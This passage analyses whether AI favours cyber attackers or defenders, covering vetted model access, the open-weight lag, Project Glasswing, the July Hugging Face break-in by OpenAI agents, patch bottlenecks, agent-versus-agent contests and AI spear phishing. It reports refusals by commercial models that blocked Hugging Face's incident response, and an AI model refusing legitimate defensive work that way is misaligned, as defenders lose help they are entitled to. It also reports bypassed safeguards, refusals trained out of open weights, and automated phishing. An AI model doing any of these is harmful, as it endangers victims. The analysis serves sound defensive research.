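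*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply on the forum GreaterWrong, agrees that the question is important but finds the graph less reassuring. Deaths don't measure the balance, because an advantage for either side can raise the death toll. An advantage for attackers should cause more wars, while an advantage for defenders can cause longer ones, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, which suggests that the strongest powers have often been able to expand over the long run. The graph's logarithmic scale can also make large changes look small, because a tenfold increase takes up the same space wherever it occurs.

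According to the reply, the worst wars have also become deadlier. The graph shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several per century afterward. One commenter thought this mainly showed that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population of what is now the United Kingdom but barely affected the global rate.

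Two further objections apply more directly to computer attacks. First, a temporary advantage can be enough, since a conquered people gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. In the example with 100 flaws, the attacker's chances are 63 percent at both p = 1 percent and p = 99 percent. Someone who measured only at those two points might conclude that nothing had changed, although an attack was nearly certain to be possible for most of the time in between. Second, an AI system may not need to defend itself against its own weapons. Poisoning the air, for instance, would harm humans but not the AI. Tabarrok's explanation works best for states, which have much more to protect from copied weapons than a criminal with a few rented servers does.

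Total harm can rise even if AI improves attack and defense equally, because attackers may make more attempts. In the earlier dental example, a human who tries 40 practices a year breaches two. Suppose that with AI one attempt in twenty still succeeds, but the attacker can now try all 4,000 practices. The attacker would then breach 200.

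## Who gets the strongest tools, and when

In the calculations above, attackers and defenders had the same AI at the same time. In practice, a new model reaches people in stages over several months, so the first premise of the defender version holds only for defenders who get it early. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations a model that it had decided not to sell to the public, months before anyone could download a comparable one. It did not choose organizations like the company that makes booking software for 4,000 dental practices.

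### Four kinds of access

Some models are never released, and only the developer's staff can use them. The stronger of the OpenAI models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was one of these. OpenAI (2026) called it an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. After the incident, the company encrypted the model and restricted its own researchers' access.

Developers give other models only to defenders they have vetted. OpenAI has offered vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of vetted access, which have been in place since October. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. Individual applicants can get only the Defense Access tier, and Anthropic reviews every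 new applicant for the top tier with the US government. Anthropic may turn away organizations whose identity it can't confirm, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Anyone with an account can use a public model with safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, blocks some risky security requests and passes them to a weaker model. The booking software company can use such a model to look for flaws in its own code, but the safeguards may interrupt it when it analyzes malware or checks whether an exploit works.

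Nobody controls who uses open-weight models, and their users pay only for computing. The largest models need hardware that a dental practice doesn't own but could rent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, estimates the cost of a long attempt, using 100 million tokens, on one of its simulated networks. The closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each cost about $85, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai cost about $46. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

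Mythos Preview, the strongest vetted model, was much more expensive. Once their free credits ran out, Anthropic's partners were to pay $25 per million tokens it read and $125 per million it wrote. Breunig's figure of $12,500 for one Mythos attempt is what 100 million tokens would cost if the model wrote all of them. Agents mostly read, so the real cost was probably far lower.

### How far open-weight models trail

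AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released that February, on short hacking tasks. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6's in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

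The newest estimate is slightly longer. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For AI ability in general, it found an average lag of four months since January.

Two security companies, however, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). One reason for the disagreement may be that public tests overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 general benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. The government estimates are more useful here than the companies' because they cover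 a wider range of hacking tasks, though they could easily be off by a few months either way.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

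However, Kimi K3 did complete AISI's 32-step attack on The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became known as the first model to do so. Kimi K3 typically got stuck around step 17. A spy with one target would want a more reliable tool, but one success in ten is enough for a criminal with a thousand poorly defended targets. GLM-5.3 has gone further on browsers. Epoch AI found that it built exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

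If a lag of about six months holds, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by around the middle of 2027. Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company in all twelve of its attempts.

### What attackers can use in the meantime

Defenders' head start is shorter than the lag, because criminals don't have to wait for open weights. The NCSC found that illegal resellers also supply attackers with closed models, and the Cairn attacker apparently used Claude Code alongside DeepSeek. Safeguards on closed models still hinder attackers, since a developer can spot a suspicious account and close it. Resellers can't offer a model that only vetted organizations can use, unless one of those organizations leaks its access.

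Once criminals have an open model, its built-in refusals hardly slow them down. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it. Anyone who runs the weights can also train the refusals away. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* concludes that access controls stop working once models spread, and adds that closed models can leak or be rebuilt by others.

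In an article by Forlini (2026), *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, CSET analyst Jessica Ji says that open models may be harder to set up, but attackers can get similar ability from them for less money. For attackers who break in using factory-set passwords, price probably matters more than having the latest model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders an advantage by letting them use its Mythos Preview model first. On 7 April it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organizations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their software. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to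 open-source security groups.

About 150 more organizations joined on 2 June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The dental booking company would fall well short of that, because even if each of its 4,000 practices had 3,000 patients, an attack would affect 12 million.

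People outside the program still benefit from it. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, the dentist's laptop gets the patch too. But nobody in the program had a reason to check the dentist's booking page, so the program did most for widely used software, which already had the best defenders. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The program had roughly 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those. Even so, the first 50 or so had found over 10,000 serious flaws by June, far more than they could fix quickly.

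The head start was also shorter than it looked. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June, nine weeks after the first partners got access but only one week after the hospitals and water companies that joined on 2 June. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep its hacking ability from attackers for longer. Within weeks, though, the US government received reports that someone had bypassed them, and it used export controls to block Fable 5 and the vetted model Mythos 5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

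OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.5, was already close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability. In CAISI's tests, with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on building exploits and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, with 71 percent to 66. A criminal who could get past OpenAI's safeguards would therefore not have been far behind Anthropic's partners.

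In August Anthropic began letting large business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not instruct the model directly, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This makes misuse harder, because an attacker would have to pass off somebody else's code as their own and would still not get an exploit. If the booking software company was such a customer, it got this tool four and a half months after the first partners. In June Anthropic had expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On the shorter estimate, the booking software company would have had a little over three months to find its flaws before attackers could.

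### Findings that nobody else gets

A developer can hold back what a model discovers as well as the model itself. Suppose an unreleased model finds a weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The developer tells its government and advises everyone to switch to newer standards, but doesn't name the algorithm or publish the method.

This would be the strongest kind of head start, since an attacker wouldn't even know which algorithm to study. But most defenders wouldn't know either, so a bank couldn't check which of its systems had the weakness and would have to rely on the general advice to switch. Another developer with an equally strong model might make the same discovery. If open-weight models reached that level six or seven months later, the bank would have about that long to switch before anyone could search for the weakness. The estimate is rough because the lag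 was measured on hacking tasks, and this would be a mathematical discovery.

### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, safeguards meant to stop attackers hindered a defender. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. The language model system that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts raised the alarm. Staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to learn what the agents had touched and which passwords they had taken.

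Hugging Face's staff first sent the records to two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The records were full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face concluded that the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So the staff ran GLM-5.2, which was about four weeks old, on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected, and none of the attack data or stolen passwords left the company.

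OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords that had turned up in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The attacking agents thus included a model available only inside the laboratory and had reduced safeguards, while the defenders had public models with full safeguards. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face was milder in its own disclosure, writing that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model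 tested and ready before an attack.

The refusals hampered the investigation, but there is no sign that they delayed the first alarm. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models that had broken in, but it was good enough to read the intruder's records. That job is apparently easier than breaking in, so defenders may not need models as strong as the attacker's for every task. Hugging Face's problem was that it lacked permission to use the models it had first chosen. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its program for vetted defenders, which might have prevented the problem had it happened earlier. Applying during the attack would probably have been too late, since the attack lasted five days and even under its current program, Anthropic allows itself seven business days to reply.

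### The dispute over restricting open weights

People who oppose restrictions on open models made the case one of their main examples. The signatories of the July open letter on Microsoft's site accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't recall a released model and can hardly trace altered copies. They answer that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI signed within days although most of their models are closed, and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics had already warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

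Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses, so the ban wouldn't stop them. He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. In Anthropic's statement, he gives biology as his main example of a field where broad access might favor attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defenses take years. That example doesn't carry over directly to software, where a patch can be ready within days. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

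The proposal applies the same rules to open and closed models, but it would probably restrict open ones more. If a closed model fails the test, its developer can add filters and monitoring and release it anyway. Users can remove most safeguards from an open model, so one with dangerous abilities might never pass. Amodei mentions research on training methods that could change this.

The best reply to him is that defenders who depend on closed models can lose them at any time. In June a government order cut off even the vetted users of Mythos 5, and in July a safeguard locked out Hugging Face during an emergency. Criminals keep the open models they have already downloaded and buy closed ones from resellers. Restrictions could therefore leave law-abiding defenders with less dependable tools than criminals have.

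This is a strong argument against taking away existing open models, but a weaker one against holding back each new one for a few months. If GLM-5.2 had come out three months later, Hugging Face would have had to use something like DeepSeek V4-Pro, which might or might not have coped, but attackers would have had to wait too. Developers can delay releases even without a law. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in the summer to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and released them by October. American policy has so far leaned away from delaying open models. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

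In the same article, Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. If he is right, a few months' delay helps the hospital more than the gang.

Suppose the booking software company gets access to a strong closed model two months after the model's first release, then needs another three months to find the flaws, fix them and get the practices to update. It finishes in month five. If open-weight models catch up in month seven, the company has two months to spare, but if they catch up in month four, its customers are exposed for a month. Holding back the open model for three months would close that gap, provided the company had started the work.

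## Whether defenders can use AI as freely as attackers

In the last example, the booking software company needed three months to find its flaws, fix them and get 4,000 dental practices to update. AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to find and fix flaws, but it does little to get the update installed at each practice. The second premise of the defender version, that defenders can use AI as well as attackers can, is therefore close to true for companies that write software but much weaker for most organizations that only run it.

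### From a flaw to an installed patch

An attacker who finds a flaw has to build an exploit and run it. Defenders have more steps, and different people are responsible for them. As Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an outsider who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker and commonly allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. The maker then checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is (triage), writes a patch, tests it and releases it, often on a fixed date such as Microsoft's monthly "Patch Tuesday".

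The users' part comes after that. According to Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, users have to check that the patch works with their other programs, install it everywhere and confirm that everything still runs. AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others:

| Step | Who does it | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Anyone with a copy of the program | Much faster and cheaper |
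| Report | The finder | Quicker to write, so makers receive many more |
| Triage | The maker | Models can try to reproduce a flaw, but people mostly decide |
| Patch | The maker | Models can write many patches, which people review |
| Testing | The maker, then users | Models can write tests, but some conflicts appear only on users' own systems |
| Release | The maker | Little, where dates are fixed |
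| Installation | Every user | Little |

Guo and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found no work on using AI to deploy patches. They cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix.

When AI speeds up only some steps, the remaining steps limit the gain. Suppose a flaw in the booking software takes 30 days to find and 40 to triage, patch and test. The company then waits 10 days for its next release, and a typical practice takes 100 days to install the update, for a total of 180 days. If AI makes finding, triage, patching and testing ten times as fast, the total falls by about a third, to 117 days. With the same speedup, an attacker who needs 30 days to find the flaw and 20 to build an exploit goes from 50 days to 5.

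### Why a defender's mistake costs more

The best-known argument that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers is *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026 by David Chismon of the NCSC. It opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact, and automated tools do well with such signals. A defender's agent often gets no signal, since a quiet week may mean that a change kept intruders out or that nobody tried to get in. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a defender acts on live systems that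 the organization depends on. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all the staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop the business from taking orders, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by their own security staff, except that they can't reprimand the attacker.

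A made-up case shows why defenders have reason to keep the human check. An agent proposes a new firewall rule. Without it, a company has a 1 in 500 chance of a break-in that would cost $200,000, so the rule is worth $400. But there is a 5 percent chance that the rule will cause an outage costing $10,000, an expected loss of $500, so letting the agent act alone loses the company $100 on average. If a technician checks the rule for $50 and catches nine out of ten bad ones, the company comes out nearly $300 ahead, but it can then change its defenses only as fast as the technician works. A 5 percent error rate would hardly matter to an attacker. Cairn's agents failed in eleven out of twelve attempts, but each attempt cost only about $4.

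Much of the delay for defenders comes from decisions about money and blame, which an AI agent can't make for the company, however good the agent is. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) cites the NCSC's examples: getting the money to replace an old server, finding a time when the systems can go down for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break.

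The argument that defenders are more constrained is weaker for some kinds of defensive work. A software company can run an agent on a copy of its code, where a mistake harms nobody. It can often check the agent's work too, because certain flaws make a program crash, and the company can test whether a patch stops the crash. Attackers also don't always know whether they have succeeded, as the false reports in the GTG-1002 campaign showed.

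Caution can also become the more expensive choice. If attacks double and the chance of a break-in rises to 1 in 250, the firewall rule in the example is worth $800, and the company gains by letting the agent act alone. Having a technician check the rule would still be better on average, but a company without a technician to spare might reasonably accept more automation and the outages that come with it.

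Chismon suggests that defenders start by using agents for low-risk work, such as summarizing threat reports, and judge other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Canceling one employee's password is low-risk by most of these criteria, because it affects one person and is easy to undo. Hugging Face's analysis of its July break-in was similarly low-risk, since the model only read records.

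### Why attackers might gain first

Guo and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by looking at each stage of attack and defense. They expected AI to help attackers more in the short term, partly because many defensive abilities are also offensive ones. A criminal can use the same tool a software maker uses to find flaws, and could repurpose an agent that installs patches across a network to install malware.

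The reverse is less often true. Attackers want scale, so they can use a new model while it is still unreliable, but defenders want reliability and may hesitate to trust a detector that can't explain why it blocked a program. Guo and colleagues also expected that large companies could afford to build AI into their security work, though it would take them time. They expected organizations that lag behind to gain little at first, because even a perfect alarm is of limited use to a firm with nobody to respond to it.

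Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 they found that most AI attacks on computer systems existed only in research, while AI-assisted fraud against people was already widespread. They predicted that more of the attacks on computer systems would move into real use, and that happened in the campaigns of fall 2026.

They also describe how the advantage could reverse. Defenders could get new models first, as Project Glasswing's members later did. AI could write patches and check them automatically, which would let defenders fix flaws sooner. As defenders removed more flaws, the remaining ones would become harder to find, which is the defensive saturation in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Harsher penalties for attackers could also help.

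The most ambitious defense is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has certain security properties. An attacker with the same AI can't find a violation of a property that holds, so this is one of the few defenses that better attacking tools don't weaken. These proofs have required a lot of expert labor, including tens of person-years for seL4, the core of a small operating system, and updating a verified program means redoing some of them. AI could do much of that work. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and it doesn't help a practice whose router still has its factory-set password.

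### Finding and patching in a competition

The other steps in using AI for defense matter little unless AI systems can write sound patches. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether they can in a final that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for planted flaws and tried to repair them without human help. Together the finalists found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent.

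They therefore patched about four in five of the flaws they found, which suggests that writing patches was not a severe bottleneck even for 2025 systems. The 16 percentage points of flaws that they found but did not patch are still a problem, because an attacker with the same systems could have found those flaws too and exploited them while defenders worked on a repair. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, though systems from the challenge did find and patch previously unknown flaws in real software, including one that Guo and colleagues describe in the SQLite database.

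The competition covered discovery, patching and part of the testing, but not persuading a maintainer to accept a patch, waiting for a release date or getting anyone to install it.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches, each between two teams of AI agents. The teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent could log in to its machine with full control, while the attacking agent received only its target's address.

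The result depends on what counts as a successful defense. The 23 matches gave 46 team results:

| What counts as success | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: patched a flaw and kept all services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defense: did both and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

On the loosest definition, defense beat attack by a margin that chance would rarely produce. On the two stricter ones, attack did slightly better, but by a margin small enough to be chance. Balassone and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the claim that AI favors attackers.

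The data are too few to show that the sides were equal. For the middle definition, the uncertainty range runs from an advantage of about 14 percentage points for defense to one of about 22 points for attack. The strictest definition also leaves out teams that patched nothing but were never broken into. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so if "defended" means that the attacker did not get in, the defenders succeeded in 72 percent of cases. An organization such as a dental practice would probably prefer that measure, as long as its services, such as online booking, still worked.

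The way teams won is better evidence for Chismon's argument than the success rates are. Only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner were decided by an attacker capturing the files that earned points. In the other 8, the team that lost fewer points for services that weren't working won. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login. The practice machines were small and ran few other programs, so an agent on a hospital network would have more to break.

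Other features of the contest limit how far its results apply to real attacks. Fifteen minutes is very short for an intrusion with several stages, and the defending agents could make changes without approval. People sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents, and the model is much weaker than those of late 2026. The two lead authors also work for the company that makes the software used to run the agents, and they urge defenders in the paper to adopt such software.

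### Record numbers of patches

By late 2026 some companies were using AI to find and fix flaws on a much larger scale than any competition had. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

The best measurement of such gains comes from Mosk, who compared the first twelve partners in Project Glasswing, plus IBM, with 267 Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. In the six months after the project's launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms. A typical Glasswing firm had been disclosing 29 flaws a month and now disclosed about 36 more. The increase included many serious flaws, as well as complex ones that no automatic test can confirm. The number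 credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Mosk also compared the members with 26 large firms outside China, using data up to May, and got a lower, less certain estimate of about 40 percent. Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect other differences between the members and the Chinese firms, though the second comparison also left out the months when the members' disclosures rose most.

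Among published flaws, Mosk found no sign that more discoveries had slowed repairs. Relative to other companies, the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by one outside program, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Their repairs were already slow, since they had been fixing only 28 percent of such reports within 90 days. The groups that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

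These figures leave out flaws that companies have found but not yet fixed or published. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, most of them still undisclosed, while the 13 firms together published only about 470 more flaws a month than before. At that additional rate, they would need about 21 months to publish 10,000. The backlog may clear sooner because about 50 organizations took part in the search, but companies were clearly finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them.

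### Flaws waiting for maintainers

Large companies pay people to process reports, but many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. So about 4 percent had a recorded fix.

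Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone recording the fix. Even so, the count is a reason not to treat discoveries as a measure of security. A discovery makes nobody safer until users have the patch, and in the meantime there is a record of the flaw that a thief might want.

Maintainers also have to deal with reports of flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program that many other products use to transfer data, ended its bounty payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Checking such reports takes the maintainer far more time than producing them takes the sender. Suppose a model writes a plausible report for ten cents, a maintainer needs two hours to check it, and one report in twenty is real. The maintainer then works 40 hours for each real flaw,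 while the senders spend $2. AI can help check reports too, for instance by requiring a working demonstration and running it automatically, but the maintainer has to set that up and pay for it.

Outside researchers have become more useful to the companies that Anthropic left out of Glasswing. Mosk found that those who had worked only on members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The members' own teams were now competing with them for the same flaws. That competition sends skilled people toward software that strong models have not yet searched. It probably won't send many to a booking program with 4,000 customers, because researchers usually go where bounties are paid.

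### The race after a patch comes out

Publishing a patch helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Mosk cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. AI makes it faster to turn a patch into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes.

In the invented booking software example, AI shortens one kind of exposure and lengthens another. If an attacker and the company start searching for the flaw on the same day without AI, the attacker has an exploit after 50 days and the typical practice has the patch installed after 180, so the practice is exposed for 130 days. With AI on both sides, the figures are 5 and 117, and the exposure falls to 112 days. If the attacker instead waits for the patch and works backward from it, building the exploit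 takes 20 days without AI and 2 with it, while installation takes 100 days either way, so the exposure rises from 80 days to 98. Only faster installation, not faster patch writing, can close this second gap.

So far attackers have exploited few of the flaws that become public. In Mosk's data, which cover January 2024 to October 2026, they were known to have exploited about 0.9 percent within two months. The extra disclosures by Glasswing firms don't seem to have led to more attacks. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within a month of publication, which started at 1.4 percent, fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms.

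Most of that fall comes from the growth in disclosures. The share went from 1.4 percent of 29 flaws a month, or about 0.4 exploited flaws per firm, to 0.5 percent of 65, or about 0.3. Mosk found no change in the number exploited. The companies had mostly removed flaws that attackers weren't yet using. This may prevent attacks later, since someone else would eventually have found some of those flaws, but six months of data can't show how many.

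Keeping up with 1,400 fixes is also easier for users than it sounds. Microsoft combines many fixes in one update, which the dentist's laptop can install overnight. This is harder for a hospital, whose staff want to test each update first because it might disable a scanner or an old records program. Murphy and Stone note that AI can help by ruling out flaws that don't affect a particular organization's systems. If only 20 of the 1,400 flaws matter to a hospital, its staff can test those fixes first. Wrongly ruling out a flaw would leave it unfixed but wouldn't cause an outage.

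According to The Record, the NCSC has nonetheless warned of an AI-driven "patch wave", in which new flaws emerge faster than most organizations can fix them. Mosk's data don't show how many organizations are keeping up, because they cover when companies released patches, not when users installed them.

### Fewer flaws in new software

The whole path becomes unnecessary if the maker removes a flaw before anyone installs the program. AI review is well suited to this because the code isn't live yet, a false alarm takes up only a developer's time, and no customer has to do anything. Attackers typically can't search the code first, unless it is open source. Murphy and Stone therefore expect a significant shift toward defense in the long run.

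They thought the gain would be small at first, because most of the code in use had already been written and AI was worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Suppose AI review removes 80 percent of the flaws from new code, and a company replaces 10 percent of its remaining old code each year. After one year, its program has 8 percent fewer flaws. After five years, 59 percent of the old code is still there and the program has about a third fewer flaws. Models that can safely rewrite old code would reduce flaws faster.

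AI also introduces flaws. Guo and colleagues report tests from before mid-2025 in which leading models often wrote insecure code. A company that uses AI to write ten times as much code therefore needs AI review just to stay as secure as it was. The companies best placed to write and review code with AI are again the ones with security staff, though their customers benefit without needing to know about it.

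### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

The British government wants to automate the later steps as well. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and repair weaknesses in important networks. The NCSC argued for the project in July 2026 by saying that some work that once took attackers weeks could now take minutes (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*).

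Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes the plan, in which "red" agents would look for ways in and "blue" agents would contain or repair what they found, within limits set by the network's owner, the government or regulators. The agents would share what they learned across organizations, and the system could block a known malicious web domain for the whole country. The system would start with government and critical sectors, with commercial versions to follow.

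Sharing is the part that attackers would find hardest to copy. If an agent detects a new attack at one hospital, every other hospital could block it within minutes. A campaign against 1,000 targets might then get only a few tries before its method stopped working, which would reduce the advantage of scale. Mistakes would spread just as fast, since a rule that wrongly blocks a payment service would block it everywhere. By Chismon's criteria, a nationwide block has the greatest possible reach but is easy to reverse.

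The NCSC says the project faces "significant delivery challenges". According to CPO Magazine, in July the agency had not answered journalists' questions about when it would move from blueprint to implementation. In September Chismon called safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem and told organizations not to wait for it. Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly doubted that agents could work at machine speed on old systems with slow patching. One asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a national scan.

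Michael Jepson, who runs security tests for the firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that British organizations are often most exposed through weak passwords, poorly enforced two-factor authentication and bad configurations. Agents could find many of these. A national scan might find that the dental practice's router still has its factory-set password, but the owner would have to change it or agree in advance to let an agent do so.

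## What the same tools do for ordinary people facing fraud

Many attacks don't rely on software flaws. An attacker poses as a supplier and sends the dental practice's receptionist new bank details, or phones a patient in the voice of a grandson who needs bail, and the victim sends the money. For the receptionist and the patient, having the same tools as the attacker mostly means being able to ask a chatbot whether the message or the story is genuine.

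A chatbot often gives the right answer, but only to people who are suspicious enough to ask. Many victims suspect nothing until the money is gone, so they depend on mail providers, banks and others who can step in without being asked. So the second premise of the defender version, that defenders can use AI as well as attackers can, is weak for individuals acting alone.

### Writing to many people and writing well to each

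Before AI, a fraudster had to choose between writing to many people and writing well to each of them. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) timed themselves researching people and writing phishing emails by hand. The research took about 23 minutes per person and the email another 10. At that pace, 10,000 emails would take almost three years of full-time work. Their AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote the email for about four cents per person, or $400 for 10,000. The profiles were accurate in 88 percent of cases.

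Personal details seem to make phishing emails more convincing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI emails based on public social-media data more realistic and less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails. The more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. But *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that a message that is cheap to produce isn't necessarily convincing, because a wrong detail about the recipient's work can give the sender away.

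### Experiments that counted clicks

Heiding and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2024, with 101 people recruited mostly through universities. The participants expected "targeted marketing emails" and had given their affiliation and field of work. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic spam (control group) | 12% |
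| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

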